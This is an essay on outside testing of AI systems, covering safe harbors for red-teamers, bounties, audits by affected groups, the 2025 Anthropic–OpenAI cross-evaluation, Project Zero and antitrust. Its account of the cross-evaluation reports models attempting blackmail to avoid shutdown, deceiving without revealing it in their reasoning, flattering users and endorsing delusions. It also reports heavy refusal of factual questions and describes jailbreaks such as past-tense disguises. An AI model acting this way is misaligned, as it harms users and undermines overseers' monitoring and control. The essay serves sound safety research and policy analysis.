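*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies voluntarily make two promises. Under a *legal safe harbor*, a company would not take legal action over good-faith research in the public interest, provided the researchers followed established practices for reporting flaws. Under a *technical safe harbor*, it would not suspend their accounts. The second promise matters because a tester with only black-box access loses all access to the system when the account closes.

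A researcher checking whether a model will help build a weapon may send the same messages as someone who wants the weapon, so a company can't exempt everyone who claims to be a researcher. But if the company alone decides who is acting in good faith, it can accuse anyone who embarrasses it of bad faith. For Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition was that this decision should not be "at the sole discretion" of the company, as it was at both Meta and Anthropic at the time.

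Jailbreak bounties give a few people some of this protection. Anthropic lets accepted hunters attack its latest model and safeguards for free, which should spare them the suspensions that such attacks might otherwise bring. The permission covers only testing that Anthropic has authorized. Hunters also can't disclose a flaw without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it.

Most affected parties would get nothing from such an arrangement. A rejected job applicant who sends a hiring system 50 altered résumés isn't trying to find a universal jailbreak and probably couldn't show the security testing experience these programs look for. Even a broad promise from an AI developer would bind only that developer, so an employer that uses the model in its own hiring system could still object to the test. An applicant who did get into a private bounty would have to give up the right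 to warn other applicants, and warning them may have been the reason for the test.

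## Testing by and for affected groups

Few bounty hunters are affected parties themselves. If the people who bear a harm find flaws that others miss, it may be because they know better where to look, have more reason to keep looking, or count as flaws things that others would let pass.

A city's chatbot might send everyone who asks about housing aid to an office with stairs and no elevator. A wheelchair user may already know about the stairs, may question the chatbot for longer than another tester would, and may consider its answer a serious failure when the other tester considers it an inconvenience. A developer could learn about the stairs by interviewing a wheelchair user, and could offer other testers a reward for persisting. But if the testers disagree about how serious the failure is, someone has to decide whose judgment counts.

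### What ordinary users find

DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, asked 23 people to look for harmful behavior in search engines, social media and other everyday systems. Over 14 days, 22 of them filed 160 reports. They came across 74 of the problems in ordinary use and found the other 86 by searching for them. In 77 reports, the user described a problem that involved an algorithm and seemed harmful, though these were users' opinions rather than verified flaws.

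Eleven participants drew on their own identities in their searches, including one who described herself as plus-size and noticed that pictures of a "group of people" left out larger bodies. The researchers also set some searches whose biases they thought they already knew, such as "wedding", but many participants pointed out problems the researchers had not anticipated, such as the absence of disabled people.

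The results also suggest that people may look harder for harms that could happen to them, though the study did not test this. The researchers paid $5 per report for up to six reports, but participants filed more than seven on average. Recruiting from marginalized groups was easier than the researchers had expected, while there were few men even though the researchers invited every man who applied.

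DeVos and colleagues had no group of experts for comparison. In *End-User Audits* (2022), Lam, Gordon and colleagues argue that experts can test only the hypotheses that occur to them. They built a tool that lets people without technical training audit Perspective API, which scores how toxic a comment is. According to Stanford HAI, a research institute, the users found the problems that experts had already discovered and others that nobody had flagged. This suggests that users can add to expert audits, but it doesn't show that they search better than experts, because the two groups worked under different conditions.

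### Members and outsiders testing the same model

An experiment at Google DeepMind came closer to separating the three causes. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had 225 testers hold 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models in January 2024, trying to make it break safety rules. Some testers had to provoke hate speech or stereotypes about people of a particular race or gender. The researchers assigned about half of these attacks to members of the targeted group and the rest to outsiders. They paid everyone for their time, so nobody earned more by succeeding.

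Other participants then rated whether the model had broken the rule. These raters normally belonged to the targeted group, but outsiders rated some of the conversations for comparison.

| | Members of the targeted group | Outsiders | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testers made the model break the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Testers made it break any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Raters said it broke the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
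| Raters said it broke the stereotype rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

(The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the two groups did not really differ.)

Members of the targeted group were not measurably better at breaking the model. The p-values imply that their true success rate on the assigned rule was probably between 9 percentage points below the outsiders' rate and 3 points above it. For breaking any rule, the range is about 1 point below to 13 above, so members could still be considerably better at provoking failures that nobody assigned.

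The design also gave testers much of the knowledge that group members might have brought themselves. Each tester received instructions naming the rule to break and the group to target. Someone told to look for stereotypes about Asian women doesn't have to work out that they are worth looking for. In the study by DeVos and colleagues, personal experience seemed to help people work out what to look for.

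Members and outsiders differed most clearly in their judgments. Across both rules, members said the model had broken the rule in 45% of conversations, and outsiders in 39%. Choosing members rather than outsiders as raters would therefore add about 60 flaws per 1,000 conversations to the count, without any further testing. Members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often excused the model if it had added a disclaimer. Outsiders, though, seemed more likely to blame the model for failing to challenge a user's offensive remark.

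A developer who averages the ratings of a general pool will barely notice this difference. If group members make up a tenth of the pool, the pool will flag about 42% of the hate speech conversations, compared with 41% for outsiders alone.

All the testers and raters lived in the United States, and they tested only in English. Knowledge of the harm probably matters more in a language the developer's own testers can't read, or in a country whose insults they wouldn't recognize.

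### Bias bounties and community audits

Twitter users noticed that the site's photo-cropping software seemed to favor white faces over Black ones. They tested it with many images and built on each other's results. In 2021 Twitter held a *bias bounty* on the same software. The company invited the public to submit evidence of bias and scored the submissions by its own rules.

Some members of Queer in AI, a group of queer AI researchers, took part in a bounty for reporting AI harms and were disappointed that its scoring rules missed common harms to queer people. Such rules give people little reason to report those harms, even if they know about them. *Bound by the Bounty* (Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 Queer in AI workshop where nine teams tried to design something better.

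The teams soon went beyond the scoring rules. Some asked how a bounty that scored problems by the number of people affected would treat harms to a small group. If 1% of users belong to the group and the software outs half of them, the problem affects 0.5% of all users and could rank below a minor annoyance that affects 2%. One team said that the right response to some systems is "you should not be doing this", a finding that a bounty for improving the system cannot reward. Participants proposed that communities run the bounties themselves and have the power to veto a system entirely.

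*Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop at the 2025 EurIPS conference, where 16 queer participants formed four groups. Each group spent 30 minutes on one kind of system, such as a therapy chatbot for queer teenagers or a free chatbot that sells advertising based on what users confide in it. The group studying the advertising chatbot worried that it might show ads for casinos to a gambler, or ads for conversion therapy to someone who had just come out.

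All four groups traced harms back to how developers define the problem and collect data. But they were following worksheet instructions to consider those stages, which may partly explain the agreement. The participants discussed descriptions of systems without testing any real product, so they could not have verified any flaws. Pranav and colleagues call the workshop a proof of concept and did not compare it with an ordinary audit.

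### Playing the part of an affected group

A developer that can't recruit affected people might ask its red team to imagine being them. Psychologists have studied something similar by comparing sincere dissenters with people assigned to play devil's advocate.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one such experiment. Each participant discussed how much compensation someone should receive, and learned that two other people also favored a low amount while a third argued for a high one. Some participants believed the dissenter was sincere, and others believed the experimenter had asked for the opposing argument. The experimenters had written all the arguments in advance and used the same ones in both versions, so any difference in participants' thinking came from whether the dissent seemed real.

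Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier study a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. In their own experiment, which measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people proposed, sincere dissent worked better than all three kinds of devil's advocate, including one known to believe the assigned position. Knowing that someone has been told to disagree therefore seems to weaken the effect of their disagreement, even if it is sincere. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that you can't argue with a person who is pretending.

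Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey tested 201 employees and managers in groups of three and found that real disagreement among the members did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did.

These experiments measured how dissent affects the people who hear it, not how many faults the dissenter finds. In the DeepMind experiment, outsiders provoked the assigned failures about as often as members did, so a red team playing a part may search well if it has good instructions. Problems are more likely afterwards, when engineers who hear a colleague complain on behalf of an imaginary wheelchair user may think of reasons why the complaint doesn't matter, and the colleague has little reason to insist. If so, a developer could have its own staff do most of the searching and have affected people choose the topics, judge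 the results and present them. This is only a reasonable guess, because nobody in the dissent experiments was reviewing an AI system.

### What people demanded in 43 disputes

Outside these exercises, people choose what to object to. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 public disputes over AI, including lawsuits, protests and petitions. Individuals affected by the system took part in 26, and campaign groups, workers or regulators brought the rest. Some challengers wanted money or a corrected decision, while others wanted an organisation to drop a system or never start using it.

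Thirty of the disputes concerned how an institution had bought, governed or used a system, while only 15 concerned the system's outputs. Some concerned both. In 2018, for example, over 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, and better accuracy would not have satisfied them. Red teams and bounties that score a model's answers would miss most complaints of this kind, so much of what affected people contribute may be a different view of what needs examining.

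Pi and colleagues sorted the institutions' responses into six kinds. Many institutions used more than one.

| Response | Disputes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defending the system | 20 | Britain's prime minister called an exam-grading algorithm "robust" |
| Avoiding scrutiny | 16 | Confidentiality agreements stopped officials in a Missouri town from telling residents about a planned data center |
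| Denying or playing down harm | 15 | An eating disorder charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot |
| Denying responsibility | 15 | Air Canada said its chatbot was a separate legal entity |
| Limiting who can bring a challenge, or how | 9 | São Paulo claimed that its metro's facial recognition was exempt from Brazil's data protection law |
| Making small concessions or delaying | 6 | Amazon kept monitoring French warehouse workers while it appealed a fine |

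Institutions abandoned the system or plan in 16 disputes and changed their policies or services in 15. In seven, affected people received money or a corrected decision. Six disputes had brought only symbolic change or none, and another seven had no outcome yet. These are not success rates, because Pi and colleagues took cases from news coverage, a database of AI incidents and earlier research, including a study of discontinued systems. Some of the coding is also doubtful. For example, they record compensation in a wage dispute at McDonald's but describe the case as ongoing in their summary.

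Affected people won fastest where they could see the harm, knew who was responsible and could point to an easy alternative. In December 2020, Stanford's hospital used an algorithm that left frontline doctors in training out of the first wave of COVID-19 vaccinations. The doctors could see this without access to the software. They protested, and within days the hospital went back to having people allocate the doses. In Idaho, by contrast, the state agreed in a 2017 settlement to replace its formula for Medicaid budgets, but in 2025 a court held it in contempt for failing to carry out the agreement.

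Missouri's experience is the most encouraging for protected access. The state published its new algorithm for determining Medicaid service eligibility before using it. Legal aid groups and a formal audit found systemic errors, and the state delayed the change. Pi and colleagues don't separate the groups' findings from the auditors', so we can't tell which review was more useful. Some people still lost benefits after the switch, but fewer than early projections suggested.

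Few laws require this kind of openness. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that the European Union's AI Act gave researchers and civil society groups no right to access data or models. A separate EU law lets approved researchers study data from very large online platforms, but Hartmann and colleagues wanted it to cover campaign groups and investigative journalists too.

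### Who speaks, who pays and who decides

The people who take part in these exercises may not represent anyone else. Both Queer in AI workshops drew on people attending AI conferences, and nobody who volunteered for the study by DeVos and colleagues called themselves "very conservative". This matters less when anyone can check the flaw, such as a chatbot giving the wrong address, than when people disagree about whether something is harmful. In such disagreements, an organisation whose members can vote out its leaders has a better claim to speak for those members than a panel chosen by the developer.

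Members of a group also disagree with each other. In the study by DeVos and colleagues, one participant thought image results for "beautiful woman" represented every race, while others saw too little diversity in the same search. Weidinger and colleagues asked raters to explain their ratings. If two ratings were far apart, a third rater read both explanations and gave another rating, and the researchers kept all three. This preserves disagreement that a majority vote would hide, though it can't settle whose view is right.

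The work can be upsetting, because testers may have to read abuse aimed at people like themselves. One team in the 2022 workshop asked whether bounties were exploitative for this reason, and another warned that reporting a harm could force someone to come out. Weidinger and colleagues, whose testing and rating took 3,236 hours in total, paid at least a living wage and let people rest or opt out. A bounty that pays only for successful reports offers less protection, since an unsuccessful tester may read the same abuse without being paid.

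Finally, a company can hold a workshop, publicize it and change nothing. Dennler and colleagues call this "ethics-washing" and want communities to control the process. A veto would give communities power, but it could also hurt some of the people it was meant to protect. Participants in the 2025 workshop acknowledged that a flawed therapy chatbot might still help a queer teenager who had no safe way to see a therapist. As a more modest safeguard, the company could promise, before testing begins, to publish the findings and respond to each one by a fixed date.

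## Testing by rival laboratories

Rival developers have the money, staff and computing power that most affected groups lack. They build similar systems, so they know where such systems tend to fail. They also have private tests that other developers can't train their models to pass.

A rival laboratory may win customers by exposing a fault in a competitor's model, so it has a motive to look for faults, but also to exaggerate what it finds. It could also use its access to learn trade secrets or copy the model's abilities. Two rivals that test each other might agree, openly or not, to keep quiet about each other's faults.

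### The 2025 exchange

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six were already on the market. Each company also tested its own models for comparison, and they published their results together in August.

Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the model that might have blocked test messages. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* describes this as special access. Otherwise the testers had roughly the same access as any paying software developer. OpenAI (2025) ran its Claude tests through a public interface, without seeing the models' weights or training data.

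OpenAI found that the Claude models were very good at keeping a secret password from users, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In the main jailbreak test, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. One simple disguise was to put the question in the past tense. Both Claude models answered when asked which tactics for promoting racism had been most effective in the past.

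An automated grader scored the answers. When OpenAI's researchers read them, they concluded that grading errors explained most of the apparent gap between Claude and OpenAI's best models. In one case, a landlord wanted help disguising discrimination, Opus 4 replied with lawful ways to screen tenants, and the grader marked the reply as a failure. A competitor that wanted to embarrass Anthropic could have published the raw scores without mentioning the grading errors.

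The results on factual accuracy were even easier to spin. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models usually answered and made more mistakes. On one test, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Suppose one model declines 70 of 100 questions and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while another answers all 100 and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. A rival could truthfully advertise that the second model makes over three times as many errors, or that the first gives less than a third as many right answers. OpenAI reported both the errors and the refusals.

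OpenAI also ran the models through 13 scenarios that tempted them to cheat or lie, repeating each one 100 times. It found almost no difference between the two companies' models overall. However, o3 usually wrote openly in its reasoning that it planned to lie, whereas Opus 4 often avoided such language even when it went on to deceive. Anyone who relies on reading a model's reasoning to catch deception could therefore miss some cases.

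Anthropic used AI agents to hold thousands of simulated conversations with the models, and its researchers also built scenarios by hand. An unofficial summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, gives the main results. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users make drugs, develop biological weapons or plan terrorist attacks, often with little persuasion. All the models sometimes attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were the most likely to end up endorsing a simulated user's delusions.

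Anthropic also reported that o3 was better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures, even though this finding could help a competitor.

### What was new

Neither company said which of the other's findings it already knew about, so we can only compare the results with what was public. Much of what they found was familiar. OpenAI had withdrawn a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering, and Anthropic had reported in June that models from several developers, including OpenAI, would resort to blackmail.

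The misuse results seem to have added the most to public knowledge, especially about GPT-4.1. OpenAI had released that model without its usual safety report, though it later posted some test scores. Anthropic's launch report for the two Claude models had no section on factual accuracy, so the refusal rates were probably new to the public.

OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings generally matched its own research priorities, but that some of Anthropic's tests, such as those on whistleblowing, covered less conventional situations than its own. It did not say that any result surprised it. OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the reports came out, and said the new model improved on several of the problems.

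Each company's tests may have missed flaws specific to the other's models. OpenAI's testers had found many of their trick conversations by attacking OpenAI's models, then replayed them to Claude. The deception scenarios, which OpenAI had designed with Apollo Research, also targeted OpenAI's smaller models. Some of Anthropic's tests, however, used a format that may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Anthropic also relied heavily on Claude to score the conversations.

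### Competitors on cooperative terms

The two companies were competitors, but they audited each other's models cooperatively. They agreed on access and published together. heise's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* notes that the teams praised each other.

The prospect of retaliation can discourage a laboratory from publishing flaws in a rival's model. Suppose two laboratories each find a serious flaw in the other's model. A laboratory that publishes alone wins $5 million of business from its rival. If both publish, these gains cancel out and each loses $2 million of business because customers trust neither. If both stay silent, neither loses anything.

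In a single exchange, each laboratory does better by publishing, whatever the other does. But if they expect to test each other every year, a laboratory that publishes when both had been staying silent gains $5 million once and then loses $2 million in each later round, leaving it worse off after three more rounds. Repeating an exchange could therefore make it less useful to the public, even if both laboratories become better at testing.

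There is no sign that Anthropic and OpenAI had an understanding to go easy on each other, and both published unflattering results about the other's models. But the researchers who ran the tests may have cared more about their scientific reputations than about sales, so the tests are better evidence of what a skilled outsider can find than of what a hostile one would find.

The companies tried to arrange another round in 2026. In September, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they had come close. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relays an account in which the deal reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it for unknown reasons. They do not appear to have published a second exchange by early December.

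### Project Zero

Companies have been testing their competitors' conventional software for much longer than their competitors' AI systems. Google set up Project Zero in 2014 to look for security flaws in widely used software, including Apple's and Microsoft's. The team reports each flaw privately and normally gives the vendor 90 days to fix it. If the vendor misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes the details.

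By the end of July 2019, the team had reported 1,585 flaws, and vendors had missed the final deadline for only 66, or about 4%. Ryan Schoen's *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) covers 376 flaws reported from 2019 to 2021. Vendors had fixed 93% of them. The table below shows the four vendors with the most reported flaws.

| Vendor | Flaws | Fixed within 90 days | Average days to fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
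| Apple | 84 | 87% | 69 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 76% | 83 |
| Google | 56 | 95% | 44 |
| Linux | 25 | 96% | 25 |

The average time to fix a flaw fell from about 80 days to 52 over roughly three years. The deadline probably helped, but vendors were also improving their security for other reasons, and nobody ran a comparison without a deadline. The counts of flaws found don't show whose software is safest, because the team chose where to look.

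Competitors have complained about the timing of disclosures and about exaggeration. In January 2015, Google's Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release a fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Chris Betz, a Microsoft security manager, said the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". The next month, Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors that were about to release a fix.

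In 2019, Google's Project Zero described websites that had been hacking iPhones. Apple did not dispute the flaws, which it had already fixed, but said that Google had created a false impression of "mass exploitation". According to Apple, the attack involved fewer than a dozen websites aimed at the Uyghur community. Project Zero's account had not mentioned Android, Google's own system. A few days before Apple's statement, the security firm Volexity had reported that attackers were also targeting Uyghurs who used Android. Google stood by its research. This case suggests that a rival's findings can be accurate while its account of their importance needs checking.

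Google also has a reason to want its competitors' software to be secure, because many people use Google's services on iPhones and Windows computers. AI developers depend less on each other's models. Project Zero needs little cooperation from those competitors, since its researchers can buy a phone or a copy of Windows and examine it, but most leading AI models run on their developers' servers, so a developer can cut off a rival's access.

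### Copying and the terms of service

Shortly after the 2025 tests, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude. It said OpenAI had broken its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to improve competing products. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, told TechCrunch that the cutoff was unrelated to the tests. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access.

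In August 2026, OpenAI also announced that it would stop supplying models to a competitor, Cursor, a coding tool that Elon Musk's company SpaceX had bought. Slashdot's *OpenAI To Cut Off AI Models For SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service.

Developers mainly fear *distillation*, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. Safety testers also collect answers, but usually far fewer. OpenAI's main jailbreak test used about 1,200 prompts per model, and one part of Anthropic's testing used about 5,000 turns of conversation per model. By contrast, Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. A limit on queries could therefore allow a good deal of testing while making large-scale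 copying difficult. It would give less protection against a rival that wanted to learn how the safeguards work, which might take only a few hundred well-chosen questions.

Companies also worry about what testers will publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over publication even by outside evaluators who don't compete with them.

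### Competition law

US antitrust law prohibits companies from agreeing to restrict competition, and even an unwritten agreement can be illegal. Sharing test results is not illegal in itself, but companies take more legal risk if they discuss unreleased products or promise to delay them.

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development of the most advanced AI, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement, since competitors can say similar things in public without one. The lawsuit concerns slowing development, not testing, but it could still make company lawyers wary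 of any joint safety work.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI did not think they needed one. NTB's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet* reports that Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published experts' answers on the subject in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems better for testing, because it could clarify what companies may share and still leave them liable if they used safety talks to fix prices or delay products.

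In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit colluded to block plastic conduit, a competing product, by recruiting people to join a US fire-safety association and vote against approving it. They won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that one of the steel companies could not claim immunity from antitrust law. An AI testing scheme would invite similar abuse if it let competitors vote on whether a model could be released.

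### Designs for rival testing

Musk has proposed that leading developers test each other's models before release. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, by Quiroz-Gutierrez, reports a July 2026 interview in which he wanted government to step in only as a last resort. *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, a Chinese account by 李 of a September talk, gives more detail. Each company would give competitors access to a new model, and the competitors would run their own tests and raise the alarm if they found a problem. Musk argued that developers stop noticing their own mistakes, and that models can learn to pass a familiar test without becoming safer. Companies could inspect the logs for signs of copying.

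If five or six companies gave each other reciprocal access, it would be harder for them to collude to stay silent than it would be for two, but they would still learn about each other's products before launch. Smaller developers might not be invited. Ehsan warns that large laboratories could certify each other and raise barriers to entry without making models much safer.

Competitors could test a developer's model through a neutral host, such as a government testing institute. The developer would give the host its model, and the competitors would supply the tests. The host would run them, check for grading errors and send each competitor only the evidence of confirmed failures. This would prevent competitors from collecting the model's answers in bulk and the developer from training the model on the questions.

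A fixed list of questions has a drawback, because a good tester often chooses the next question based on the last answer. A competitor could instead give the host an automated tester. Anthropic has released one called Petri, which its *Alignment Science Blog* describes as an open-source tool that uses AI agents to build test environments for other models. Private versions would be harder to train against than a public tool.

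Using a host does not stop findings from being kept secret unless somebody has to publish them. Project Zero adopted a policy in July 2025 that would help. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces which product is affected and when the disclosure deadline expires, but gives no technical details. An AI testing scheme could make the same kind of announcement, then publish the host's findings and the developer's reply when the deadline expires. If the developer still can't fix a jailbreak by then, the host could publish how often it works and what it unlocks, but not the prompt.

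Developers may resist because a written warning increases their legal risk. Musk said that a company's liability would be "enormous" if it released a model after a competitor had raised the alarm. That liability would give the company a strong reason to take the warning seriously, but also a reason not to join the scheme. As Ehsan points out, only companies that volunteer accumulate such warnings, and a rule that applied to every developer would remove this disadvantage.
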